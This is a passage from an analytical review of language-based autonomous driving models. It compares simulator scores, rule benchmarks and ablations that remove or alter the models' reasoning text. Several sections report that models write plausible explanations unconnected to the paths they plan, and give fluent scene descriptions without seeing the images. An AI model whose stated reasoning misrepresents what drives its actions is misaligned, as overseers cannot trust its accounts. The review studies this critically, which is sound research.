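| Alpamayo 1.5, in the later comparison | 10 billion | 913 | 1.37 ± 0.10 |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 34 billion | 913 | 1.50 ± 0.13 |

Alpamayo 1.5 appears twice, with scores of 0.81 and 1.37. Three extra scenes can't account for the difference, and the margin of error also grew tenfold. The simulator, the scoring or the driving settings may have changed, but NVIDIA gives no explanation. The data don't support the conclusion that the newest model, Alpamayo 2 Super (1.50), drives twice as far between events as Alpamayo 1 (0.73).

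Only the neighbouring rows from the same test can be compared. Alpamayo 1.5 did 11 per cent better than Alpamayo 1, but several things had changed between the two models. Alpamayo 2 Super, which has more than three times as many parameters as Alpamayo 1.5, did 9 per cent better than it, but their error margins overlap.

Training inside the simulator seems to help more. In November 2026 NVIDIA released Alpamayo 2 Edge, a model with a 2-billion-parameter backbone that writes a chain of causation only when needed. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports that closed-loop reinforcement learning improved the model's driving by 48.9 per cent over the best version trained without it. Because the model learns by driving through simulated scenes, it may learn quirks of the simulator.

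### Losing the answers but not the driving

Kim and colleagues showed that Alpamayo 1.5's driving can depend only loosely on its ability to talk about the road. To make the model smaller, they removed the parts that seemed least important, without retraining it. They tested each version in AlpaSim and on LingoQA, a set of questions about driving scenes. Their AlpaSim score rewards progress along the route and penalises off-road driving and collisions that are the car's fault. A model that answers "yes" to every LingoQA question scores 37.6.

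| Version of Alpamayo 1.5 | LingoQA | AlpaSim, 150 scenes | AlpaSim, 100 harder scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 73.2 | 0.750 | 0.510 |
| 24% removed, keeping parts important to the path | 37.0 | 0.783 | 0.546 |
| 24% removed, keeping parts important to the sentence | 30.2 | 0.660 | 0.416 |
| 24% removed, keeping parts important to either | 68.8 | 0.828 | 0.595 |

The second version did no better on the questions than one that always says "yes". It answered that there was no traffic light in a scene where the light was green. Yet it drove at least as well as the complete model. Alpamayo's sentences may still affect its driving, because the damaged model still wrote some text and the action expert still read it. But a model can lose most of its understanding of a scene, as measured by its verbal answers, without driving worse.

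Removing the text altogether also changed the results only modestly. In Seo and Joa's *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026), Alpamayo 1.5 passed 252 of 300 AlpaSim scenes with its sentence and 243 without it.

Kim and colleagues' results also show how far open-loop and closed-loop tests can disagree. When they removed 30 per cent of the model and kept the parts important to either task, its displacement error rose from 0.84 to 1.24 metres, measured on the best of six planned paths, but its score on the 150 AlpaSim scenes improved from 0.750 to 0.866. The pruned model may plan more cautiously, but Kim and colleagues did not establish why the score improved.

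### KE:SAI's small policy without language

In November 2026 the research group KE:SAI released a driving network with 68 million parameters and no language model. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (KE:SAI, 2026) reports that the network beat NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim. It is about 150 times smaller than either. The researchers trained it on about 1,800 hours of public driving data, in under a day on one computer with eight graphics processors. NVIDIA trained each Alpamayo model on 80,000 hours.

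The network receives the current front-camera image, another from one second earlier, the car's speed and, optionally, points on the intended route 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead. As in Alpamayo, the path planner starts from noise. The training method is meant to counter the ego-state shortcut, which in a closed loop makes the car brake too late when the vehicle ahead slows down.

KE:SAI therefore adds the tempting inputs late:

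1. The network first learns to recognise the road and other road users from images, without planning anything.
2. A planner then learns to drive from those features and the current speed, with no route points.
3. Finally, the planner receives route points, but the software hides each one 91 per cent of the time.

All three points are hidden in $0.91^3$, or about 75 per cent, of training examples, so the planner has to work out where to go from the images. Without this precaution, networks tend to steer towards a route point even when it lies off the road.

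This result shows that a planner doesn't need a language model or anything close to Alpamayo's size to match Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim, but it doesn't show that language makes driving worse. The KE:SAI network had some advantages in this test. About seven hours of its training data came from AlpaSim's reconstructed scenes, so it had been trained on images with the same artificial look. Most of the rest came from the Physical AI AV dataset, part of the same NVIDIA collection as the test scenes. It can also use route points, while Alpamayo 1 has no route input to indicate which branch to take at a fork.

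Alpamayo had advantages of its own, including far more data and, in version 1.5, reinforcement learning. Because so many differences favor one side or the other, we can't tell how much of the gap between the scores is due to language, size or data. KE:SAI's comparison also leaves out Alpamayo 2 Super.

Small differences in AlpaSim can also be noise. *SIMFORGE-D1.5*, a compact driving model, drove each of 94 scenes once, as did Alpamayo 1.5 and a version of it modified to run faster. The two versions of Alpamayo averaged 0.65 and 0.72, although the modification was meant to change only the speed of computation. SIMFORGE-D1.5 scored 0.62, and its developers concluded that the test could not rank the three.

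The simulator is still changing too. NVIDIA, KE:SAI and HKU run a public AlpaSim competition. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) describes how the organisers corrected a fault on 22 October 2026 that had recorded false failures, then rescored every existing entry. They also extended one deadline after concerns that KE:SAI had released a strong new baseline near the end. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version of the simulator produced it.

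An average score is limited evidence for the claim about unusual situations, because rare scenes hardly affect it. A direct test would train the same network on the same drives, with and without language, and report results on rare scenes separately. NVIDIA's comparison on 75 scenes comes closest, since both versions learned from the same clips and the scenes were difficult. But NVIDIA chose those scenes for their dense traffic, which isn't necessarily rare.

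## Question-and-answer tests of common sense and traffic rules

Advocates also claim that a model trained on driving manuals and other text can apply traffic rules and everyday knowledge to scenes that weren't in its training data. Driving scores don't isolate this ability, so researchers have mostly tested it by asking the models questions.

Suppose a driver wants to turn right at a red light. In San Francisco the driver may stop, check and then turn, but in New York City that is illegal unless a sign permits it. To follow the New York rule, a model has to know the law, work out where it is, see the light and any sign, decide to wait, and produce a trajectory that ends at the stop line. A written question tests only knowledge of the law. A question with a picture can test everything up to the decision, but neither kind tests whether the car would stop.

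### Looking up the local law

*Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents LLaDA, a system that gives GPT-4 passages from the local driving handbook rather than relying on the model's own knowledge of local law. LLaDA's input is text containing the current plan, a description of the scene, anything unexpected, and the handbook. GPT-4 first reduces the situation to one or two keywords. A program finds the handbook paragraphs that contain them, and GPT-4 then rewrites the plan with those paragraphs in its prompt. In the main example, a car in New York is about to turn right on red when another driver honks, and the new plan is to wait.

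Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 did not give accurate local instructions without the handbook. LLaDA is therefore evidence that a language model can use a rule it is given, but not that it learned the rule in training. GPT-3.5 in LimSim++ also relied on supplied information, since it needed a stored memory to determine that it could enter a junction without stopping.

Even with the handbook, one of the printed answers is doubtful. When an ambulance comes up behind a car on a German motorway, LLaDA's answer is to move right, which is the American rule. German law requires drivers in the left-hand lane to move left and everyone else to move right, opening a corridor between them, so the answer is wrong for a car in the left-hand lane.

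The researchers also asked 24 people to judge eight of LLaDA's answers, with the relevant law in front of them. Participants judged that the answer strictly followed the law in 70.3 per cent of ratings, and that it was very or extremely useful in 82.8 per cent. In at least one rating in eight, therefore, a participant found an answer very or extremely useful but did not judge it to follow the law strictly.

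LLaDA made almost no difference to the accuracy of planned paths. GPT-Driver, fine-tuned on the Singapore part of nuScenes, planned paths for recorded drives in Boston. LLaDA's guidance lowered its average error from 0.63 to 0.62 metres. Traffic keeps left in Singapore and right in Boston, but GPT-Driver's prompt includes the car's recent path, which may already indicate which side to drive on.

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Driving with Regulation*, built a more thorough legal search for Boston. GPT-4o describes the camera images, and a program finds the five sentences closest to that description in state law, city regulations, the Massachusetts driver's manual, twelve court cases and ten unwritten norms. GPT-4o then separates binding rules from advice and checks each possible action against both. An action is compliant if it breaks no binding rule, and safe if it also follows the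 advice. The system chooses only from actions that are both compliant and safe.

In two of the printed examples, GPT-4o called a legal maneuver illegal until the search gave it the text of the rule. Massachusetts allows drivers to turn left on red from one one-way street into another and to pass a stopped school bus on a divided road.

A third example seems to go wrong in the other direction. The car is going straight at a T-junction without signs, and the search returns advice to make sure that other drivers are yielding, even if you have the right of way. With this advice in its prompt, GPT-4o classified driving on at constant speed as breaking a binding rule. Without it, GPT-4o classified the same action as lawful but unsafe, which fits Cai and colleagues' definitions better.

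A search can also return a rule that doesn't apply. *GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) tests open VLMs with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 5,053 multiple-choice questions about street scenes in six countries. The questions don't name the country. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 97.0 per cent of perception questions correctly for American scenes and 16.4 per cent for Japanese ones. Japan's stop sign is a triangle pointing down, and the models often detected it without linking it to stopping.

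Adding the relevant rule to the prompt raised the Japanese score to 82.4 per cent, but adding a rule that didn't match the scene noticeably lowered the untrained models' accuracy. The models tended to accept whatever rule they were given without checking it against the picture. A car could make the same mistake if it crossed a border with the previous country's handbook still loaded.

### Driving-theory tests

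Other researchers have given models the written part of a driving test. In *Can LVLMs Obtain a Driver's License?*, Lu, Yao and colleagues (2024) compiled IDKB, a collection of test questions from 15 countries in nine languages, along with questions about traffic signs in simulated scenes. GPT-4o, the best of the 15 models tested, correctly answered 87 per cent of the multiple-choice sign questions but only 53 per cent of those from real driving tests, which also cover laws and driving technique.

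Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test*, give a finer breakdown. Their benchmark, DriveQA, has 26,000 text questions based on the handbooks of all 50 American states and Washington, DC, and 448,000 questions with images. Of the models they used without fine-tuning, GPT-4o again did best:

| Type of question | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Right of way and lane choice, in text | 97.3% |
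| Parking, in text | 93.8% |
| Speed and distance limits, in text | 76.7% |
| Traffic signs, in images | 93.8–95.1% |
| Right of way at junctions, in images | 50.5–60.4% |

GPT-4o answered right-of-way questions almost perfectly when the question described the junction in words, but got almost half wrong when it had to work out the layout from a picture. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the text score comes from a version that also retrieved passages from the handbooks. The picture questions are still closer to real driving, because a car has to work out the layout from what it sees.

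Language models' weakness with speed limits matters less for driving, because a conventional program can look up the limit on a map and compare it with the car's speed without error.

Scores also depend on how plausible the wrong answers are. When Wei and colleagues replaced the wrong options for sign questions with other signs of the same category, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.1 to 79.4 per cent. On text questions, it scored 92.0 per cent on the full set and 78.9 per cent on a harder set. The text questions may have been easier for GPT-4o than for other models because GPT-4o wrote them from the handbooks. The researchers then checked them by hand.

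A driving test mostly asks about one rule at a time. On the road, several apply at once and some of them conflict. For example, a driver may have to make way for an ambulance where a solid line forbids changing lane. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DriveCombo*, a benchmark from Westlake University and Li Auto, arranged questions in five levels, from a single rule to a direct conflict between an obligation and a prohibition. Each question comes with four frames from the CARLA simulator and four possible answers, so guessing gives 25 per cent:

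| What the question involves | GPT-5 pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule | 86.9% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Several fixed rules, such as signs | 83.7% | 82.2% | 77.2% |
| Several rules about other road users | 72.1% | 71.0% | 70.3% |
| Both kinds together | 69.8% | 69.6% | 68.0% |
| Rules in conflict | 44.2% | 44.0% | 43.1% |

Thirty human drivers scored above 98 per cent on a sample of 100 questions from each level. Errors in reading the images explain little of the models' drop. GPT-5 pro still scored only 47.4 per cent on questions about conflicting rules when it was given a written description instead of the frames. The models seem much better at applying individual rules than at judging which rule takes priority.

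Training on such questions helps, though not enough. The open model Qwen3-VL-8B initially scored 35.0 per cent on conflicts. Step-by-step reasoning raised this to 36.8, adding retrieved rules raised it to 40.9, and fine-tuning on DriveCombo's training questions raised it to 60.2.

*TRIP-Evaluate* (Gong, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a broader test, put 837 transport questions to a range of models and also found that reasoning under rules remained weak, although text scores were improving. All the commercial models in the two tables are from 2025 or earlier, so a newer one, such as the GPT-6-Astra that drove in XMind, might do considerably better.

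### Good answers without a picture

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that answer correctly about a scene have actually looked at it. Their benchmark, DriveBench, has 20,498 questions, which they put to 12 VLMs under 17 conditions. One condition used clean images, 15 used images degraded by problems such as fog, water on the lens or a failed camera, and one used no image.

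The models still gave fluent, plausible answers when the images were damaged or missing, and they scored about as well without any images as with clean ones. They mentioned damage to the images only when prompted directly about it.

Part of the explanation is that the questions are easy to guess. In DriveLM, the dataset DriveBench is built from, "going straight" is the right answer to about 78.6 per cent of the multiple-choice questions about the car's next movement. Xie and colleagues rebalanced these answers for DriveBench. But answers to open questions can also be guessed, because the usual automatic scores reward text that resembles a good answer. For example, "Slow down and watch for pedestrians" is sensible advice on most city streets, whether or not anyone is crossing.

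A VLM can rely on general knowledge instead of what it sees, much as VAD could rely on the car's speed when its cameras went blank. The common sense that advocates value therefore also lets a model explain a scene it has not seen, and a reader can't tell from the explanation that it did so.

Models can often answer GeoDrive-Bench questions from the relevant rule and the list of options alone, even though the benchmark's writers tried to keep the questions from giving away the answers. Ma and colleagues tested three models without the images. InternVL3-8B's accuracy fell from 61.0 to 48.5 per cent. But when the prompt contained the relevant rule, the model scored 65.5 per cent without the image, better than with the image and no rule. The same was true of the other two models.

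### CausalDriveBench

Seeing everything in a scene is still not the same as knowing what matters in it. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, tested whether models can tell which objects affect the car. They sort visible objects into three classes, and illustrate them with a car driving through a junction on a green light, a pedestrian beside the crossing and a parked car on the right:

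- The light is **active**, because the car is proceeding on account of it. Formally, an object $X$ is active if the car's state $S$ (its speed, acceleration and change of heading) would have been different had $X$ been absent for the previous two seconds: $S(G) \neq S(G^{-X})$, where $G$ is the scene and $G^{-X}$ the scene without $X$.
- The pedestrian is **dormant**. They don't affect the car now, but would if they stepped into the road. A dormant object must be able to become active through one realistic change within half a second.
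- The parked car is a **distractor**. It is in plain view and has no realistic way of affecting what the car is doing.

The questions follow a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with one level added below it. The added level covers which objects affect the car. The next covers what tends to go together, such as a green light and a moving car. Intervention questions cover what would change if, for example, the light turned red. Counterfactual questions start from what happened, such as the car driving on, and cover whether it would still have happened if the light had been red.

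The test has 7,285 questions about scenes from nuScenes. Claude Opus 4.6 used images, maps and recorded movements to draft the classification of objects, and human reviewers corrected 46 per cent of the drafts, usually by changing an object's class. A later check of 365 questions found three errors. The labels are still careful judgements about why a human driver acted, much like those in BDD-X, because nobody can remove a traffic light from a recording and rerun the drive to see whether the driver would act differently.

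For 1,000 questions, the researchers also made a reference trajectory for the altered scene. One language model predicted how the other road users would change, another chose positions for the car, and a program checked whether the path caused a collision or left the road. Of these questions, 209 are intervention questions and 791 are counterfactual.

Chembu and colleagues tested ten driving VLAs and three general VLMs. In the table, the errors are average distances in metres over three seconds, first from the path the human drove and then from the reference path after an intervention:

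| Model | Type | Correct answers | Error, recorded scene | Error, altered scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason-2 | General | 70.6% | 1.79 | 3.46 |
| ImpromptuVLA-7B | Driving | 69.3% | 1.27 | 5.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | General | 66.0% | 3.68 | 5.76 |
| OpenREAD | Driving | 63.8% | 3.97 | 4.34 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | General | 62.9% | 7.71 | 4.81 |
| ORION | Driving | 57.3% | 8.10 | 7.88 |
| UniDrive-VLA | Driving | 54.9% | 0.68 | 2.90 |
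| RecogDrive | Driving | 54.3% | 1.19 | 4.30 |
| SafeAuto | Driving | 49.4% | 5.43 | 4.53 |
| WiseAD | Driving | 39.4% | 2.91 | 1.97 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Driving | 36.9% | 1.31 | 2.70 |
| SimLingo | Driving | 34.0% | 4.65 | 5.07 |
| OmniDrive | Driving | 24.1% | 5.39 | 4.51 |

Most of the questions need only a yes or no, so random guessing would score 45.8 per cent. The best model scores about 25 points above that, and four models score below it. A model that merely lacked the knowledge should score near chance, so the lowest scores need another explanation. One possible explanation is that the scoring program marks an answer wrong if it cannot read it. Alpamayo 1.5 did much better on LingoQA's questions, so its 36.9 per cent here may be partly due to not following the answer format.

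A bias towards answering "no" could also inflate a model's score. ORION was right on 78.1 per cent of questions about distractors and 30.3 per cent of those about active objects, which is roughly what to expect from a model that usually answers that an object does not matter. Two other language models graded the reasoning behind its answers on a scale from 0 to 2, and ORION averaged 0.19.

**Training for driving seems to reduce this ability.** Four of the driving VLAs share a language model with one of the three general VLMs, and all four did worse than their general counterpart. OpenREAD scored 2.3 points below Qwen3-VL-8B, and Alpamayo 1.5 scored 33.7 points below Cosmos-Reason-2. Chembu and colleagues attribute the differences in these losses to the rewards used in training. They say a model loses least when its answers are rewarded separately from its trajectory, and most when the rewards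 tie its reasoning to familiar trajectories. This is plausible, but there are only four pairs, and the models also differ in training data and architecture.

The loss still matters for the common-sense claim because developers often start from a general model, as Waymo did with EMMA, and assume it will keep its knowledge.

**Question accuracy showed no clear correlation with path accuracy.** UniDrive-VLA had the smallest trajectory error on recorded scenes but came seventh on the questions. Across the 13 models, the correlation between question accuracy and trajectory error was −0.1. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5, so this result doesn't rule out a link. Recorded paths are also a poor test of one, because every model received the car's past motion and could extrapolate from it.

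The altered scenes are more informative because a model can't do well in them just by continuing as before. UniDrive-VLA's error rose from 0.68 to 2.90 metres. Some models kept to nearly the same path, some swerved wildly, and some defaulted to stopping. The researchers credit only WiseAD with adjusting its plans in proportion to the change, although it answered just 39.4 per cent of the questions correctly. They also replaced the models' reasoning text in a small experiment, and the results again suggest that what a model writes is only loosely connected to the path it plans.

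These errors are also hard to interpret, because each altered scene has only one reference path. Suppose the light is red and the stop line is 25 metres ahead of a car doing 10 m/s. One driver brakes immediately at 2 m/s², while another waits a second and then brakes at 3.3 m/s². Both stop at the line, but after one, two and three seconds their positions differ by 1, 2.3 and 2.3 metres, an average of 1.9. WiseAD's average error of 1.97 metres could therefore come from lawful stops, and a path with a smaller error could still run a red light.

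### Knowing a rule and obeying it

Several groups have tried to show that learning rules improves driving. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen-VL-chat on nuScenes alone and another on nuScenes plus IDKB. The second had an average error of 0.77 metres, compared with 1.13 for the first, and a collision rate of 0.37 per cent, compared with 0.61. They describe the difference in collision rate as a 65 per cent reduction, but the figures give 39 per cent. IDKB also contains much besides rules, including many images of roads, so a fair comparison would have given the first copy the same amount of driving text and images without the rules.

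DriveQA and DriveCombo report similar gains in path planning on nuScenes for models first trained on rule questions. InternVL-2.5-8B's error fell from 3.06 to 2.71 metres after training on DriveQA and to 2.53 after training on DriveCombo. All three errors are several times larger than the error from assuming that the car keeps its speed. As DriveQA notes, nuScenes is uneventful and has few signs, so a planner rarely has a chance to break a rule.

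Some developers leave obeying traffic rules to conventional software. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) combines a rule-based planner, RAD, with a language model planner, LAD. At every time step, RAD generates possible paths along the car's lane and neighbouring lanes. It scores each path much as NAVSIM does, so a collision or leaving the road can rule a path out however good it is otherwise. RAD also considers speed and direction of travel, penalises paths that make too little progress, and favours those that end closer to the destination.

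LAD receives an encoded map and list of road users, then picks a path from a fixed set. It can do this about 20 times a second, or about ten times if it writes a short explanation first. The combined system adds LAD's path to RAD's candidates and uses the scoring formula to choose among them. The language model can suggest a clever path through a confusing junction, but the system won't use it if the formula rejects it.

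This arrangement enforces only the rules that engineers have written into the software. A ban on turning right on red in one city would need its own code, which is the work LLaDA was meant to avoid. Exceptions also need code. When the car is stuck behind an obstacle, a hand-written condition in RAD lowers the penalties for leaving its normal driving area or travelling against the lane's direction. Human drivers use common sense to make the same exception when they edge round a broken-down lorry.

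Ghosh and colleagues also found that many scenarios in the "hard" benchmarks needed only better lane changing, which RAD could manage without a language model. They argue that language helps in the remaining cases, such as a crowded junction where it is unclear who should go first. But a good score on a benchmark of difficult scenes is weak evidence of common sense if an improved rule-based planner can solve many of the scenes.

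Multiple-choice tests measure part of what a model knows. They can overstate its knowledge, because the options and wording help it guess, or understate it when the model knows the answer but gives it in the wrong format. Poor results on questions about conflicting rules are still a warning, since a model that can't pick the right action from four options is unlikely to come up with it in traffic. Good results are much weaker evidence that a model will obey the rules. A model could state that it must stop for a red light, recognise the light in a photograph, and still plan a path across the stop line because the cars in its training data were usually moving.

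A direct test would examine the same model on one rule in words, in pictures and in control of a simulated car. The gap between the picture and driving scores would show how often the model breaks a rule it can recognise. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) comes closer to this than the question sets do, because it fine-tunes driving VLAs with traffic rules in symbolic form and measures how often their outputs violate those rules.

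## Experiments that remove the reasoning

A driving model's reasoning text is functional only if the car drives better with the text than without it. Researchers have tested this in two ways. Some train a second model that never learns to write reasoning, and compare the two. Others train one model with reasoning and stop it from writing the reasoning while it drives. The results can differ, because a model may learn about roads by training on explanations and still gain nothing from writing them while driving. Waymo's and NVIDIA's main comparisons use a second model, so they measure the effects of training on reasoning and of writing it while driving together.

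### The developers' comparisons

Hwang and colleagues trained one version of EMMA to output only a trajectory and another to write a four-part rationale first. Both learned from Waymo's internal recordings and planned five seconds ahead from two seconds of history. In an open-loop test, the rationale improved planning by 6.7 per cent.

Versions with only some of the parts show where the gain came from. A description of the weather, road and lanes made no difference on its own. Listing the critical objects with their coordinates improved planning by 1.5 per cent, and stating a high-level decision improved it by 3.0 per cent. The object list and the decision together improved it by 5.7 per cent, and adding a description of what the objects were doing raised the total to 6.7 per cent.

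The decision was therefore the most useful single part of the rationale. A program computed its training labels from the path the human driver went on to take, so a label such as "keep my current low speed" roughly summarizes the trajectory the model has to predict. Learning to predict that summary first may well make the full trajectory easier to predict, but this benefit has little to do with common sense. Since EMMA did about as well when it wrote the rationale after the trajectory, most of the benefit probably comes during training.

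NVIDIA's comparison has a better baseline. For *Alpamayo-R1*, the researchers took one pretrained model and fine-tuned three copies on the same clips. One copy learned to produce only a trajectory, one to write a high-level decision first, and one to write the full explanation first. The figures are errors in metres over six seconds:

| Open-loop test | Trajectory only | Decision first | Explanation first |
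|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.955 |
| Ordinary scenes, 3 billion parameters | 0.976 | 0.927 | 0.908 |
| Ordinary scenes, 0.5 billion, with route | 0.834 | 0.821 | 0.794 |
| Difficult scenes, 0.5 billion, with route | 0.994 | 0.928 | 0.868 |

The explanation helped in every row, by between 2 and 13 per cent. NVIDIA's headline gain of 12 per cent comes from the last row. The copy that wrote only a high-level decision achieved just over half of that gain, 6.6 of 12.6 centimetres.

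All these errors are for the best of six planned trajectories, but a car can follow only one. The six plans may be more varied when the model writes a different explanation for each. That would raise the chance that one of them is close to the human's path, even if the model's first choice is no better. The first choice can be much worse than the best of six. In a separate test of the half-billion-parameter model, the average error of its most likely trajectory was 2.12 metres.

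That test was part of a reinforcement learning experiment in which better explanations alone did not bring the model's trajectory closer to the human's. The researchers first rewarded the model only for good explanations, as graded by another model. Its average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but its trajectory error rose slightly, from 2.12 to 2.19 metres, and reasoning-action agreement fell from 62 to 53 per cent. The rate of close encounters, however, improved from 6.9 to 5.8 per cent. When the researchers also rewarded agreement between the text and the trajectory, agreement reached 85 per cent and the error fell to 1.92 metres.

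The evidence from closed-loop tests is weaker. The clearest gain in NVIDIA's comparison was that Alpamayo-R1 left the road less often than the trajectory-only copy. Seo and Joa's test of Alpamayo 1.5 comes closer to removing only the text, and the model passed only nine more of the 300 scenes with the text than without it.

### DriveMind

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, ran the most thorough removal experiments. They built their dataset, DriveMind, from nuPlan, a large collection of recorded human driving with detailed labels for lanes, traffic lights and road users. DriveMind has about 50,000 samples from 61 types of scene. To keep ordinary driving from dominating the dataset, they sampled each type in proportion to the square root of its frequency, so a scene type 100 times as common as another has only ten times as many samples.

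Each sample keeps its parts separate, so an experiment can remove one at a time. The images come from eight cameras at a single moment. The text input gives the car's current velocity, its positions and velocities over the past three seconds, and a navigation point on the road ahead. The target output is a long passage of reasoning that ends in a driving decision, followed by a three-second trajectory.

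GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning from the correct positions of nearby objects and the path the human driver was about to take. Its instructions were to write as if it were predicting that path. People checked about 5,000 samples and sent back only two. As in BDD-X and NVIDIA's data, these are sensible explanations written after the fact.

Song and colleagues then fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-VL, an open VLM with 7 billion parameters, on different versions of the dataset. They tested each copy on 200 scenes from each of 14 types. These are the results for a three-second horizon, with both scores out of 100:

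| What the model had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, with reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 | 0.33 m |
| No reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 | 0.33 m |
| No reasoning and no images | 92.92 | 92.54 | 0.32 m |
| Reasoning, but no past path | 82.82 | 87.93 | 0.78 m |
| Reasoning, but no past path or current velocity | 57.70 | 81.32 | 2.04 m |
| Reasoning, but no past path, velocity or navigation | 54.56 | 79.19 | 2.26 m |

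Removing the reasoning made no difference on this test. A model with neither reasoning nor cameras drove as well as one that could see the road and describe it.

The paper's open-loop score is so coarse that a three-second plan can be several metres off and still get full marks, so near-identical scores could hide real differences. That is unlikely here, though, because the average errors are just as close. The collision rate was slightly lower with reasoning, at 2.15 per cent against 2.55 without it. But in the same experiment with LLaVA-1.6, another open VLM, the copy with reasoning had a higher collision rate (3.05 per cent) than the copy with neither reasoning nor images (2.09 per cent).

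The result holds even in the hardest types of scene, such as turns and lane changes, where the closed-loop score was 88.56 with reasoning and images and 88.84 without either. Where the car was waiting for a pedestrian to cross, the model without them scored almost as well as the full model, with 95.06 against 95.27. It couldn't detect the pedestrian, but a car that has been standing still for three seconds will usually stay still for three more. This is the same ego-state shortcut, found here in models that also write several paragraphs describing the scene.

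Training the two skills separately did not help. A model that first learned only to write reasoning, and then learned to plan with its own reasoning as an input, scored 91.64 and 91.45. Removing the text about the car's motion and route lowered the scores to 49.61 and 74.62.

### Changing the text, the images and the stated speed

A model that can do without reasoning might still use it when available, so Song and colleagues interfered with the copy trained on everything as it ran. When they replaced the camera images with a contradictory scene, its scores were practically unchanged at 92.36 and 92.27. They then kept the original images but replaced the driving decision at the end of the model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene. The model wrote its trajectory after this false decision and still scored 92.39 and 92.17.

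The sentence stating the car's planned action therefore had almost no influence on what the car did. The swap left the rest of the reasoning in place, including descriptions of nearby vehicles and their positions, so this test alone doesn't rule out that those parts had an influence.

The next experiment looked at attention. When a model of this kind computes its next token, attention weights determine how much it draws on each earlier one. The researchers added up the weights while the model was writing its trajectory:

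| Share of attention on | Early layers | Middle layers | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Velocity, past path and navigation | 11.5% | 17.9% | 27.0% |
| The model's own reasoning | 17.1% | 21.1% | 19.4% |

Most of the remaining attention went to other text. Song and colleagues' interpretation, that reasoning and planning are "almost entirely disconnected", is stronger than the table supports. The reasoning gets about a fifth of the attention in every part of the network, and more than the motion and navigation data until the final layer. But the reasoning is also much longer, so its share per word is small. Attention is also weak evidence of cause. A model can attend to a token that makes no difference to its answer, and information from the images may reach the trajectory through text tokens that absorbed it earlier.

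The researchers also designed a probe that needs no training and works on any model that receives its speed as text. It adds a false sideways velocity, equal to a fraction $\delta$ of the car's speed $v$, and measures how far the end of the planned path moves. To compare scenes, they divide that by the distance the false velocity would carry the car in the planning time $T$:

$$\text{RID} = \frac{\text{shift in the end of the path}}{\delta\, v\, T}$$

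For a car travelling at 10 m/s, a $\delta$ of 0.1 adds 1 m/s of sideways speed, or 3 metres over three seconds. The relative intervention degree (RID) is 1 if the end of the planned path moves 3 metres, and 0 if the false number doesn't change the path.

At a $\delta$ of 0.02, the path moved by an average of 0.55 metres and the RID was exactly 1. At 0.1, the path moved by 5.89 metres and the RID was 2.17, so the model overreacted to the false velocity. GPT-4o, which the researchers had not trained to drive, moved its path by 2.55 metres at the same setting, and its RID was 1.35. In one printed example, the model still writes that the car should stay stopped for a red light and pedestrians, but its planned path swerves to the side.

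Song and colleagues argue that a model that used its cameras would correct the false velocity, but the images show only one moment, and a still photograph doesn't reveal how fast a car is moving or in which direction. The past path could have exposed the error. The same problem affects the bottom rows of the main table, which omit the speed. Even an excellent human driver couldn't tell from photographs where the car would be in three seconds, because at 12 m/s it would travel 12 metres further than at 8 m/s. The collapse in those rows shows that the task requires knowing the speed, but it doesn't show that the model uses speed as a shortcut.

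In the last probe, which is harder to dismiss, the researchers kept the current velocity but mirrored the sideways part of the past path, so that a car that had been drifting left seemed to have been drifting right. The planned manoeuvre changed direction too. In every case they inspected by hand, the model's text still gave correct reasons for the original direction, but its trajectory followed the false history. The paper doesn't say how many cases they inspected.

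### What reinforcement learning did and did not test

Song and colleagues also tried to repair the link between the reasoning and the plan with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and training favors those that score above the group's average. They rewarded accurate positions, accurate velocities and use of the required format for the reasoning and the plan. After this training, the model with reasoning scored 92.25 and 91.74, slightly worse than before.

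They suspected the reasoning might be too poor to be worth using, so they added a reward for mentioning the traffic lights, signs and road users that mattered. The model learned to mention more than 70 per cent of them on average. At a $\delta$ of 0.1, its path still moved by 5.77 metres.

The researchers conclude that even advanced reinforcement learning cannot restore the connection between a model's text and its trajectory, but none of their rewards depended on that connection. A model could get the maximum reward for a good trajectory and a good but unrelated description. Their result matches NVIDIA's finding that rewarding explanations alone lowers agreement between the two. When NVIDIA rewarded agreement directly, agreement rose. Agreement alone still wouldn't show that the trajectory depends on the text.

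### The decoupling hypothesis

Based on these results, Song and colleagues propose the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, which holds that these models plan mainly from the text about the car's motion and route and largely ignore both the images and their own reasoning. The reasoning would then be a by-product of training rather than a step toward the decision. They consider this decoupling a basic feature of current fine-tuning methods for such models.

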